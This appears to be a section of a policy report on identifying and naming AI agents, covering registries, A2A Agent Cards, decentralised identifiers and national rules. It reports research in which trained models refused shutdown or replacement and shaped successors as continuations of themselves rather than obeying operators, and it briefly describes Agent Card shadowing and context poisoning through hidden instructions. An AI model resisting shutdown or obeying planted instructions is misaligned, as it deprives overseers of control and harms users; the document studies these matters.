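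The protection depends on how many people have the same permission. If the bank issued a permission for exactly twenty boxes of paper cups, and only one café asked for one that week, everyone could guess whose it was. Tighter limits prevent more mistakes but make the holder easier to recognise.

Anonymity also leaves the supplier with nobody to pursue. This matters little when the bank has paid and the worst outcome is a returned order, but much more if the assistant can damage the supplier's systems, because a banned agent that came back with another permission would look like a new visitor.

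### The reply from people who want stronger identification

Hadfield and colleagues argue that people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse. They would ask for more identification as the stakes rise, for instance before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or synthesises biological materials. In such cases a victim's losses may exceed any deposit, so an anonymous permission is not enough.

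Amazon replied that shops have a right to choose their partners, and that apps that buy things for customers should "operate openly" and accept a shop's refusal, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. This is a reasonable argument that an agent should disclose that it is an agent, but not that it should reveal its user.

Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials, gives the example of a traveller, Sarah, who lends her airline login to a household assistant. The assistant spends 120,000 of her miles without her permission. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or someone may have hijacked the account, and the airline can't tell which. Indicio wants a government or bank to issue Sarah a credential that she uses to authorise her agent. However, the airline already knows whose account it is, but it lacks proof that Sarah approved the purchase. A delegation token could provide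 that proof without giving other companies a shared identifier for her. Indicio's own design gives the agent a separate, unlinkable connection with each business.

An agent that misbehaves in many places at once is a harder problem for the minimal view. In Chan and colleagues' example of an agent spamming forums, the deployer investigates because several services complain about the same ID. With pairwise identifiers, each service would complain about a different ID, and the services would have to send their complaints to the registry, which could work out that they all concerned one agent. With anonymous credentials, not even the registry could link the complaints.

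### Who could unmask the owner

The registry's most dangerous power is that it can connect every identifier to a person. If services also had to contact it each time they dealt with an agent, it would see every transaction. Indicio's Trevor Butterworth makes this objection to central lists of approved agents, and adds that an agent would stop working whenever the list's operator had an outage. Signed identifiers reduce the problem because a service can check the signature without contacting the registry.

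Hadfield and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive records with a neutral third party, which would release them only through due process of law after an agent had caused harm. The registry could also keep only the link between identifiers and record numbers, while a separate organisation kept the link between record numbers and names. A corrupt employee or a hacker would then need access to both to connect an identifier to a name. A court could still order both organisations to cooperate, so the protection would depend on the courts.

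The deployer is also a privacy risk, because it can usually see everything the assistant does, however little the shops see. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal a deployer's records of which user has which ID, or that an overreaching government could demand them.

A large shop could refuse to serve agents whose owners did not give their names, so it might not need to unmask anyone. Under the workshop's proposal, the principal's identity would be a standard part of an agent's profile, and a shop could easily ask for it. If most shops asked, they could match customers by name, and pairwise identifiers would protect nobody. Hadfield and colleagues say that their scheme needs no new legislation and could start with voluntary adoption by industry. They also want clear rules on who may use ID data and for what purpose, but a shop as powerful as Amazon seems unlikely to follow such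 rules unless a regulator can enforce them.

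## What a name should pick out when systems copy, split and change

A registry can give an agent one identifier everywhere or a different one for each shop, but somebody first has to decide what the identifier refers to. The café's supplier could name at least six things in a complaint. It could name the weights of the model that the helpers ran on, the ordering product that a company deployed, or the single instance that placed the order. It could also name a persona, the character that a model plays, such as the polite assistant its developer trained it to be. The last two options are the purchasing assistant and its helpers as one group, or only the principal, the café owner.

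While one agent works through one conversation on one model, it makes little difference which of these the supplier picks. The choice starts to matter when the software changes, and four kinds of change are common:

- Copying starts a second agent from the same weights and instructions, but without the first agent's history.
- Branching continues one conversation in two directions, so the two agents share a past.
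- An update replaces the model while the agent is in use.
- Deletion ends the running agent and erases its stored conversation.

| A name for | After copying | After branching | After an update | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Covers both agents | Covers both agents | Changes | Stays in use |
| The deployed product | Covers both agents | Covers both agents | Changes if the deployer says so | Stays in use |
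| The instance | The copy needs its own | Each branch needs its own | Stays, if the conversation continues | Refers only to old records |
| The persona | Covers both agents | Covers both until one changes character | Stays, if the new model plays the same character | Stays, if other agents share the persona |
| The cooperating group | Covers the copy if it joins | Covers both while they cooperate | Stays, if the group holds together | Stays, if other members remain |
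| The principal | Covers both agents | Covers both agents | Stays | Stays |

Names for the weights or the product last a long time, but thousands of strangers' agents share them. An instance's name picks out one agent, but a helper may run for only a few seconds, and after that its name is useful only for searching records. The principal's name still applies when the software is copied, split or changed because it doesn't refer to software, but for the same reason an engineer can't use it to identify which process to stop. Personas and groups are harder to use because, although a computer can check whether two weight files are identical, someone has to judge whether two agents have the same character or are really working together.

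### Eighteen Claudes, or one

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A homeowner accepts an offer from the Claude app to speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, some to measure the network and others to consult an analysis service that runs on GPT-7. A group of small, cheap Qwen agents examines the router and looks for nearby access points, and the household's Alexa works with all of them. Twenty minutes later Alexa reports that the connection could be 60 per cent better, and the homeowner declines to read the details.

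Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, which is a federal crime. The Qwen agents had exchanged data with a network-mapping service called MeshBoost, and an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the routes. MeshBoost says its AIs only pass on what users provide. The Qwen agents stopped running months ago, and nobody admits to running that build of Claude.

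How many AI actors does the story contain? The Claudes began as identical copies, so they might count as one. They also had separate tasks and memories, so they might count as eighteen. The Qwen agents might be actors too, or just tools that the others used. Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why such counting is hard:

- In a swarm, it is difficult to tell which beliefs and goals belong together.
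- Agents from different developers can work together closely, so counting by model could split up a team.
- An agent can gradually receive new weights, instructions and memories, like the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces every plank. No accepted rule determines when it has become a different agent.
- Some instances exist for one small task and others for years, which makes it hard to find a rule that suits both.
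- A copy may include only the weights, or also the instructions and the whole conversation so far. If there are two copies, it may be unclear which is the original.
- Nobody can reliably read an AI's goals from its weights, so observers have to infer them from behaviour. Two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

Good records would solve part of this. If every agent in the story had carried a signed ID linked to the agent that started it, investigators could have traced the unknown Claude and learned what the vanished Qwen agents did. They still wouldn't know whether penalizing one Claude would affect the other seventeen.

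### Anna and Betty

Arbel and colleagues think a name has to answer that question if the law is to deter AIs directly. They explain why with fictional identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong.

Suppose first that Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna. Then punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour, so the law needs to tell the twins apart and punish the one who did it.

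Now suppose the twins share a goal and neither cares which of them achieves it. Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, because Betty then stays free to pursue that goal. She may also give Betty all her money before a court can seize it. In this case, the law works better if it treats the twins as one agent and punishes both. The right way to name the twins therefore depends on how their goals are related, which nobody can tell by looking at them.

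The argument assumes that an AI's goals are stable enough for a penalty to interfere with them, and that the AI learns about the penalty in time to act differently. It also assumes that someone outside can find out which AIs share goals.

Even identical goals may not unite two copies. A climber who wants to reach the top of Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend gets there. Similarly, an AI might want to be the one that helps a user, so a copy's success wouldn't satisfy it. Philosophers call such goals indexical. Two copies with identically worded instructions could then be as separate as the twins in the first case.

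Deterrence is also only one reason to name someone. Another is to obtain payment. In a Brazilian paternity case that Arbel and colleagues mention, a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit to it. The court ordered both to pay child support. Deterrence depends on knowing who was responsible, but the child's claim could succeed without that knowledge. The café's supplier doesn't need it either if a solvent company will pay.

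### What a user is talking to

Philosophers have approached the problem by asking what users are talking to when they talk to a chatbot. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He calls this entity a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which means roughly that its behaviour makes sense if we treat it as having beliefs and desires.

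*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the main candidates that Chalmers considers. One is the model, the mathematical function that the weights define. Chalmers rejects it because it is an abstraction, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across conversations to have one consistent set of beliefs.

A name could also pick out the physical instance, the hardware that runs the model. But successive messages in one conversation can go to different data centres, so by this standard the user would keep talking to someone new. One chip can also serve many users at once.

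A name could pick out the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever machines do the work. Similarly, an online shopping basket remains the same basket when a different server handles the next click. But some services switch models in the middle of a conversation, for example from a fast model to a slower one that reasons at length. Under this definition, each switch would bring in a new conversation partner.

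Chalmers therefore favours the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. He wants the entity to do the actual processing, last through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires that match those it appears to have, and form a single system. The thread lasts through the conversation better than the other candidates, but it has to be spread over different machines and sometimes different models.

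Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance because of how language models work. A model processes text in tokens (words or parts of words). It stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, processing the 101st token uses 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 tokens). Each link carries 128 numbers.

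This is partly a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion because little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. The stored results carry far more than the transcript does, but a different model generally can't use them and has to start again from the text. Beckmann and Butlin accept that a conversation that switches models can involve more than one individual.

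They also defend two views that give personas a role. One locates the individual in a persona within a single conversation, and the other in a persona that a model plays across many conversations. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can give it a malicious character in unrelated conversations, and researchers have found patterns inside models that correspond to character traits. Investigators may therefore be able to detect a persona and recognise it again.

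*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) criticises Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics and leaving out phenomenology, the study of what experience is like. For an address, the mechanics are the useful part, because neither a customer with a complaint nor an engineer looking for the cause has to know whether anyone was there to have experiences. The customer needs one reference number for the whole conversation, even if the service switched models halfway through, which favours naming the thread. The engineer needs to know when the switch happened, so the record should also show each virtual instance.

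Personas are less promising as names. A fraudster can tell any capable model to imitate a well-known assistant, so the persona a stranger sees is poor evidence of which system is behind it. A developer with access to a model's internals could learn more, for instance by checking whether the same malicious persona had appeared in other customers' conversations.

### How models treat their copies

Researchers can test whether a model regards a copy as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five versions of each of five open-weight models. Each version learned, from 1,200 short questions and answers about what it was, to say that "I" refers to a different thing: its weights, its running instance, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. The researchers filtered out anything that expressed a wish, an intention, a value judgement or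 a claim to be conscious, so the training data contained no instructions to protect anything.

They then gave the models imaginary scenarios with fixed options to choose from, and collected 64 responses from each version for most scenarios. In one scenario, the model learned that another deployment had the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and had to say whether that deployment was itself. In another, a maintainer proposed to shut the model down and give its work to either the identical deployment or an unrelated one. In a third, the proposal was to make an extra copy that would not improve the work. The table gives the mean for the five models, in per cent.

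| What "I" refers to | Identical deployment "is me" | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Approves an extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | Under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Model family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| Instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

Models that identified with their weights usually agreed to stop if an identical deployment would take over, but usually refused if the replacement was unrelated. Models that identified with their instance refused in both cases, since their own process would end either way. The family version's 39 per cent is somewhat misleading, because in many of its negative answers the model described both deployments as parts of one family without calling the other one "me".

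The training made each model version more likely to reject a change that would end the thing it identified with, by 8 percentage points for goals and 52 for instances. It often also made the version more willing to accept other changes.

This complicates the twins argument, because Arbel and colleagues want names to follow the way goals are grouped, and a developer may be able to regroup them with a small amount of training. Two versions of the same model could look alike to a registrar even if one treated its copies as itself and the other treated them as strangers. Ending a single instance might then be almost no penalty for the first but a serious one for the second. The models without the added training hardly ever called a copy "me", and they accepted an identical replacement slightly less often than an unrelated one. That looks more like the twins who don't care about each other, although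 a model could care about a copy without thinking it was the same individual.

Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a more capable successor. In 96 per cent of responses, models without the added training chose a successor that would follow the operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in only 41 to 46 per cent of responses, and made the successor a continuation of themselves about as often. If real agents behaved like this, a penalty that carried over to an agent's next version could influence the current one.

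The models were answering hypothetical questions, with no tools and nothing at stake. The researchers trained each version only once and used another AI model to read the answers. Similar results across five models make a fluke less likely, but they don't show what an agent would do with a real budget. Arbel and colleagues report that in other tests, some models resisted shutdown more often when told that no other copy existed.

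At least one company policy already depends on what an AI's name should pick out. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly to reduce the risk that they try to avoid being switched off. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise won't reassure an agent whose goals are tied to one conversation or to a swarm.

### Software or instance: the engineers' version

Engineers who write login standards have run into the same problem without asking about minds. At the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), in November 2026, the working group for OAuth held a joint session with WIMSE, a group that works on identity for programs that run across several systems. Flanagan writes that the session discussed the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifier, and that engineers haven't always been precise about whether they are identifying a piece of software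 or a particular instance of it. When an agent creates a sub-agent to do part of a task, for example, it is unclear whether the service dealing with the sub-agent needs to know which software it is or which instance.

The ambiguity is older than AI agents. Richer (2010) proposed two extra fields for OAuth, mostly for convenience, so that a user who had approved several copies of one program could tell them apart. The ambiguity became a security problem once a single company could run thousands of agents under one identifier, each acting for a different customer.

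The minutes of a June 2026 OAuth meeting (IETF, 2026) include the question of whether WIMSE's identities would be enough for agents. They also mention McGuinness's *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026), a proposal that keeps an instance's identifier separate from that of its class. A successor draft has since replaced the proposal, so the details may still change.

McGuinness's related draft for AI agents has separate fields for the instance, the software platform that runs it and the main model it uses, in addition to the company's ordinary OAuth identifier. If the company moves a session to a new model, the session keeps its instance ID, but the company must issue a new signed statement about the model. In effect, the instance ID picks out what Chalmers calls a thread. In the two-part IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, the first part identifies the system, so the same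 switch would presumably change the ID.

McGuinness also explains why an agent's cryptographic key makes a bad name, even though every agent in the scheme already has one. Companies routinely replace keys, for example when they move an agent to another machine. If the key were the name, the agent would look like a new one after each replacement, and its earlier records and restrictions would no longer apply. The draft therefore requires the ID to stay the same when the key changes.

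The model field is less dependable. It describes only the main model, and an agent may send individual steps to others. If the company upgrades the agent, an existing token also keeps listing the old model until it expires. The server that issues the tokens cannot detect an upgrade that the company never reports.

### Different jobs need different names

No single unit can do everything people want from a name. Suppose a defect in the model had turned the café owner's twenty boxes into two hundred. The developer would need to find every product that used the faulty version. A list of instance IDs would help only if each ID were linked to a model version. Even then, the developer might miss an agent that used the faulty model for only one step.

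If the assistant were still placing orders, the deployer would need its instance ID to stop it without shutting down other customers' agents. And if the supplier wanted its money, it would need the name of a person or company. (An A-corp would be a company of this kind, with AIs running it.)

Some laws leave the unit of attribution unclear. California's SB 53 requires certain large developers to assess and reduce the risk that a model will escape the control of its developer or user. Arbel and colleagues object that the law doesn't specify how to attribute an escape when a system has millions of instances and starts its own sub-agents. A developer could report that one instance had misbehaved without giving the more useful warning that every copy of the model might do the same.

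The workable approach is to keep several names and record the links between them. Philosophers may reach a similar conclusion, since Beckmann and Butlin think it possible that no single way of counting will prove clearly correct. Linking names creates a privacy risk, because anyone who held the full set could see which person used which model for which task. Most jobs need only part of the set. A recall can go ahead without customers' names, and a court deciding who owes for some paper cups rarely needs to know the model version. To limit tracking, McGuinness recommends that an instance ID last only as long as one task or session.

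It is less clear whether cooperating groups need names of their own. The main reason to name a group is deterrence, which researchers could test by giving two copies of an agent real budgets for several weeks, fining one for breaking a rule, and telling the other what happened. If the second copy became more careful when only the first stood to lose money, that would be evidence for treating them as one agent. If it changed its behaviour only when its own budget was at risk, the copies would need separate names. The researchers would have to repeat the test after a model update and with differently trained agents, because Hao and Ho's results suggest the answer could change.

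It is not yet known whether measurements inside a model can be used to identify the same persona in different conversations and to predict which agents will cause trouble. Records of real incidents would help to decide how much effort to put into each kind of name. If most faults occurred in every product that used a certain model, model versions would matter most. If most occurred only under one deployer's instructions, regulators would learn more from product names. Incident databases can show this only if each report lists the model, product and instance separately.

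## Who should issue names and keep the directories

Whatever a name refers to, somebody has to issue it, and strangers need somewhere to look it up. Two companies that already do business can exchange details directly, but the café's purchasing assistant needs a directory to request a quote from a supplier it has never dealt with. A supplier also needs one to complain about an assistant it first heard of when its boxes were returned.

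### Finding an agent for the first time

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies send each other work. Google published it in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation now looks after it. More than 150 organisations support it, according to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026).

An agent that accepts work under A2A usually publishes an Agent Card, a short file that describes what it does and how to reach it. Suppose the assistant knows only that the supplier's domain name is `cups.example`. It could reach the supplier's sales agent like this:

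1. The assistant looks up `cups.example` in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the internet address of the supplier's server.
2. It asks that server for the file at a fixed path, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. This is the Agent Card. It lists the sales agent's skills, the ways to log in, and one or more addresses that accept requests.
3. It checks the card's signature, if the card has one.
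4. It goes down the list of addresses, which the supplier has put in order of preference, and picks the first whose connection method it supports.
5. It logs in and asks for a quote. Unless the sales agent can answer at once, it opens a task and gives the task an ID that both sides use from then on.

Before signing a card, the supplier puts the text into a standard order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same characters. The assistant does the same with the card it received before checking the signature.

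Ghumare describes two attacks that the security firm Palo Alto Networks identified. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so orders go to the attacker. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions, which the other side's language model reads.

A signature exposes a card that someone has altered, but an attacker can also write a new card and sign it with their own key. If the assistant fetches the public key from whatever address the card lists, the forged card will pass. Ghumare therefore advises developers to check the signature and then decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A website certificate doesn't settle that question either. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the certificate authenticates a domain, not the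 agent behind it.

All this assumes that the assistant has the supplier's domain name. If it is looking for any supplier of paper cups, it has to search a directory, and A2A has no standard way for software to query one, according to the A2A Project. Jimenez and colleagues describe several kinds of directory that already exist. One is a website where people browse a hand-picked list of A2A agents. Another works like a search engine, visiting domains and indexing the descriptions it finds. Cisco runs part of a shared directory that spreads its records over many servers, so that no single company holds the whole list. In some designs an entry expires unless the agent renews it, which removes entries for agents that no longer exist.

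These directories use different formats, and no standard lets them exchange entries. An agent can therefore be easy to find in one and missing from another.

The IETF approved a working group on agent discovery in October 2026. Its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), covers discovery within a local network, within an organisation, and between parties that already have a trust relationship. It leaves out searching the wider internet and managing agents' identities. At a meeting in July about whether to form the group, Jonathan Rosenberg had called internet-wide discovery "unsolvable", according to the IETF's notes. The narrower scope makes a usable standard more likely, but it does little for a supplier with a complaint about a party it has no existing relationship with.

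### Where to send a complaint

An Agent Card is mainly for people and programs that want to give the agent work. The fields listed in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* are much less useful to other callers.

| Purpose | What the card offers | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent work | At least one address that accepts requests | Yes |
| Stop a task | The same address, which accepts requests to cancel | Yes, though the agent can refuse |
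| Find out who runs the agent | The provider's name and website | No |
| Read the instructions | A link to documentation | No |
| Make a complaint | No field | |
| Report an emergency | No field | |
| Deliver legal papers | No field | |

A2A's cancel request is for the customer who started the task. Someone else whom the agent is harming would not normally have the task's ID or permission to cancel it. California requires a 24-hour priority telephone line for robotaxis, but A2A has no equivalent for an agent that is emptying someone's account.

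The café's supplier may also find no Agent Card for the ordering helper. A card describes an agent that receives work, and the helper was sending an order. A program can place orders through A2A without publishing a card of its own.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card for agents that visit websites and sign their requests. The card would describe the agent's identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys. The draft takes its fields from an existing OAuth list, which includes a field for contacting the people responsible for a program. A complaints address would fit in that field, so no new one would be needed.

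Until something like this is common, the supplier can fall back on the domain name, if there is one. ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, requires the companies that sell .com and similar names to publish a contact for reports of abuse. These companies can suspend a domain, but that would take down everything on it, including other customers' agents.

A2A lets developers add their own fields through extensions, so they could add a contact for complaints and emergencies without a new version of the protocol. The contact would be more useful if the protocol also required the provider's name, because an A2A agent can currently be open to anyone without revealing who runs it.

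### Who can create, change and cancel a name

Cards and directories depend on names, and whoever can cancel a name has power over the agent that uses it. The table compares four kinds of issuer. It includes two versions of decentralised identifiers because they work so differently.

| Issuer | Who creates the name | Who can change what it leads to | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State body | The state, or an organisation it authorises | The same body, usually at the owner's request | The same body |
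| Domain name system | The owner of the domain | The owner | The owner, or the companies that manage the domain |
| Decentralised identifier on a website | Whoever controls the website | Whoever controls the website | As for a domain name |
| Decentralised identifier made from a key | Anyone | Nobody | Nobody |
| Registry based on hardware | A central registry, after a check on a chip | The agent, using its registered key | Nobody |

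#### Domain names and agent name services

The owner of the domain `cups.example` can name a thousand agents under it without asking anyone. Jimenez and colleagues found four proposals for putting agents' details into the DNS. The simplest would store one line of text under the label `_agent`, containing the agent's address, its protocol and, optionally, a public key. The proposals differ on how much information belongs in the DNS, and two of them use different labels, `_agent` and `_agents`.

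Agent name services add a registration office to this system. In one design, the office checks that a company controls its domain, issues a certificate for the agent, tells the company which DNS records to publish, and records the registration in a log. Rating services can read the log and combine it with other evidence, but the office itself does not judge how agents behave.

The main weakness of domain names is that owners only rent them. If the ordering helper's maker goes out of business and its domain lapses, a stranger can register the domain and receive messages meant for the old agent. The stranger also inherits whatever reputation other companies have attached to the name.

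#### Decentralised identifiers

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that comes with rules for finding the public key that controls it. The name has three parts: the letters `did`, a method, and a string that the method explains how to read. The Agent Network Protocol, a rival to A2A, uses a method called `wba`. Software that meets the name `did:wba:cups.example:sales` resolves it as follows:

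1. It reads `wba` and selects that method's rules.
2. The rules turn the rest of the name into a web address, here a file called `did.json` in the `sales` folder of `cups.example`.
3. The software downloads the file over an encrypted connection. This file is the DID document, which lists the agent's public keys and can also list addresses for contacting it.
4. It asks the agent to sign a fresh random number, and checks the signature with one of those keys.

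This is less decentralised than it sounds, because whoever controls the website can replace the keys and whoever manages the domain can make the file unreachable.

Another method, `did:key`, builds the name from the public key itself, so the software has nothing to download and no company can interfere. But the name can never move to a new key, so if a thief copies the private key, the owner has to abandon the name and tell everyone about the new one. Some other methods keep the document on a blockchain, where the holder of the controlling key can update it.

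Each of these methods shows that the same party is still in control but not who that party is, so a supplier could have that party's valid DID and still not know whom to bill.

#### A registry that counts chips

All the names so far are cheap, so an agent with a bad record can get a new one. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, an Internet-Draft last revised in October, tries to make names scarce by tying them to hardware. Many computers contain a security chip with a secret key that never leaves it, and the manufacturer certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Registration has four main steps:

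1. The agent sends the manufacturer's certificate to a registrar, one of several competing companies that sign agents up.
2. The registrar sends a challenge that only that chip can answer.
3. The registrar computes a fingerprint of the chip's public key, and the central registry checks that no other agent has used it.
4. The registry draws a random name of 20 consonants, in the style of `id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg`, and never gives it to another agent.

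The names contain no vowels or digits so that none of them spells a word or looks like a famous number. Otherwise people would register agents in bulk and keep the names worth selling. Registrars can sell readable nicknames separately. If somebody wins a dispute over a nickname, the registry permanently retires it rather than giving it to the winner, so squatting on a company's name earns nothing.

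The hardware maker therefore vouches for a chip but doesn't control the name, and nobody can revoke the name. A shop can refuse to deal with the agent and a registrar can stop issuing credentials, but the record stays. Keeping the record helps accountability, because cancelling a name can hide its history.

A fraudster who wants a thousand names of the strongest kind needs a thousand chips, which would cost $50,000 if each one were a $50 plug-in security token. This would deter someone posting fake reviews, though perhaps not someone planning a large theft.

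The scarcity has awkward effects. The registry never frees a chip for reuse by another agent, so someone who buys a second-hand computer may be unable to register a new agent with it. Rented cloud servers usually offer virtual chips, which Drake puts in a weaker class because a cloud company can create them at will. Agents with only a software key can register in the weakest class. The strong version would be of little use to the café's helpers, which ran briefly and probably on rented machines, but it fits a delivery robot much better.

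The draft is one person's proposal, without the IETF's endorsement. Drake works at 1id.com, which has built an implementation.

### Codes from a government

China's market regulator announced a set of standards for connecting AI agents on 26 June 2026. The standards aim to put all AI agents under a unified identity management system, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). The seven parts of the series, GB/Z 185-2026, cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, discovery, interaction and tool use. The series combines a naming system with a Chinese counterpart to A2A.

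The standards do not bind anyone. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* calls them "guiding technical documents" (GB/Z), which in China rank below both mandatory and recommended standards. But the government wants companies to use them, and companies that sell to the Chinese state may feel they have little choice. Ma reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that in May 2026 three government bodies, including the internet regulator, called for stronger implementation of key standards such as those for connecting agents. (Ma counts eight documents where the other reports count seven.) The China Electronics Standardization Institute led the drafting and worked with more than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University.

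By July 2026, agents in key industries had received more than 2,000 codes at a promotional conference in Beijing. Lin and Zhang, who reported on the event for the news service ECNS, describe each code as a unique and traceable digital identity. How much 2,000 codes cover depends on whether each one refers to a product or a single instance. That many products could already reach millions of users, while one busy company could start that many instances in a minute. Lin and Zhang do not mention who can cancel a code or how its holder could appeal, and those rules will determine how much power the issuer has.

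Estonia's plan for agent ID codes gives more weight to authority, meaning whom an agent acts for and what it may do. In the café case, such a code could have shown whether the helper was allowed to draw up a payment, which a name alone can't show. A state has an advantage because it already keeps the registers of people and companies that an agent's code has to point to. It can also require the code on its own online services.

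But the same office could also see which citizens use which agents, and could disable an agent it disliked. A state body therefore seems best suited to confirming who is responsible for an agent, and it does not need to handle every lookup.

### What the law already requires

Most existing laws require an AI only to reveal that it is an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know by the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

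Neither rule lets people identify the particular AI they are dealing with. A chatbot can comply with the first by displaying "You are talking to an AI", without giving an identifier, the deployer's name or an address for complaints. The duty to inform also protects only humans. If the ordering helper deals with the supplier's software and no person is involved, it may not have to disclose anything.

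The Act does more for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It provides for a public database that lists many of them, with the provider's name and contact details. This is a directory, but it lists products, and an assistant that buys paper cups would not normally be in it.

California has had a narrower law since 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote. An operator can comply by disclosing the bot.

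China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, come closer to identifying which AI was involved. AI-generated files must carry hidden data with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Someone who receives a fake photograph could therefore trace it to a company, unless someone has removed the data. The rules apply only to content, so they don't cover purchases made by an AI.

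### One registry or many

The May 2026 version of Drake's proposal let any organisation with a domain name run its own registry of agents, and Drake expected that several operators might serve different groups. The October version allows only one registry for the whole world, because a chip could otherwise obtain a separate identity from every registry and names would no longer be scarce.

The new version tries to limit the danger by having several registrars compete for customers, letting agents move between them without changing names, and reserving for an outside body the power to replace the registry's operator, using backup copies of the data. That body does not exist yet, and an interim operator would run the registry until it does.

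The history of the web supports caution about a single authority. In 2022 Ukraine's government asked ICANN to cut off Russia's internet domains. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral, but under different leadership or a court order it might have complied.

Having many issuers creates another risk, because attackers can look for the weakest. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created false ones for Google and other sites. Browsers at the time accepted a certificate from any issuer on their lists, so the break-in endangered users of sites that had never dealt with DigiNotar. The browser companies removed DigiNotar from their lists and it went bankrupt, but sites that used other issuers kept working. If DigiNotar had been the only issuer, removing it would have broken every secure website.

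The single registry is worth its risks only where somebody needs to count agents. Someone running a website that gives each newcomer a free trial needs to know that a thousand applicants aren't one person with a thousand keys. The café's supplier doesn't care how many names the assistant has, as long as one leads to somebody who will pay. For ordinary trade, names issued by many domain owners seem good enough, with a public log to expose false registrations.

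### Different systems in different countries

The same agent could have a Chinese identity code, an Estonian one and an A2A card, and no software could tell that all three describe it. Jimenez and colleagues already find this problem among private systems, which each describe agents in their own format, with no agreed way to translate between them. Governments could make it worse if each required its own code. An agent banned in one country might then have no record of the ban under its code in another.

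China wants its standards to spread. Lin and Zhang report plans for English, Russian and Arabic versions and for cooperation with countries in Southeast Asia. SESEC links the effort to the lack of any international agreement on how to manage agents' identities. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, announced a group to develop frameworks for trusted identity that would cover both people and AI agents (ITU, 2026).

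The telephone system, which the ITU also helps to coordinate, suggests a modest goal. Countries agreed on country codes, so that any exchange can work out where to send a call, without agreeing on a single telephone company or set of rules for getting a number. Agents' names could similarly begin with a label for the issuer, and each issuer could publish its keys and a way to look names up. Courts and regulators in different countries would still disagree about what an agent may do, but a supplier would at least know whom to ask. An agent with several codes would also need a link between them, or a ban in one place would not carry over to others.

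### Would voluntary adoption be enough?

People who think agents will adopt identifiers without a law often point to HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. In 2015, fewer than half of the pages people loaded used it. By 2020, more than four in five did, although no general law required it. Let's Encrypt had made certificates free and automatic, Google had begun to favour secure sites slightly in its search results, and in 2018 its Chrome browser started to label all other sites "Not secure".

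Two features of that success may not carry over. One is that a handful of browser makers could put pressure on every website at once. No browser stands between agents and the public, though large shops, banks and the companies that filter traffic for websites could apply similar pressure. The proposed card for web-browsing agents comes from engineers at Cloudflare and Amazon, and both companies can turn unidentified agents away. They could also use that power to favour agents they like, as Amazon's critics already accuse it of doing.

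The other is that a website loses nothing by using HTTPS, whereas an agent may lose access by identifying itself. Several developers have given their agents browser names that make them look like ordinary people's browsers. A shop that blocks every agent it recognises gives those developers a good reason to continue.

HTTPS also became universal in its least informative form. An ordinary certificate shows only that a server belongs to a domain. Companies could pay for a stronger kind that required the issuer to check their legal identity, and browsers displayed the company's name beside the web address. Few sites bought one, and most visitors didn't notice the name. In 2019 Chrome and Firefox removed it from the address bar. Voluntary adoption of agent names could similarly produce millions of valid identifiers that help agents connect, but very few that lead to a responsible company.

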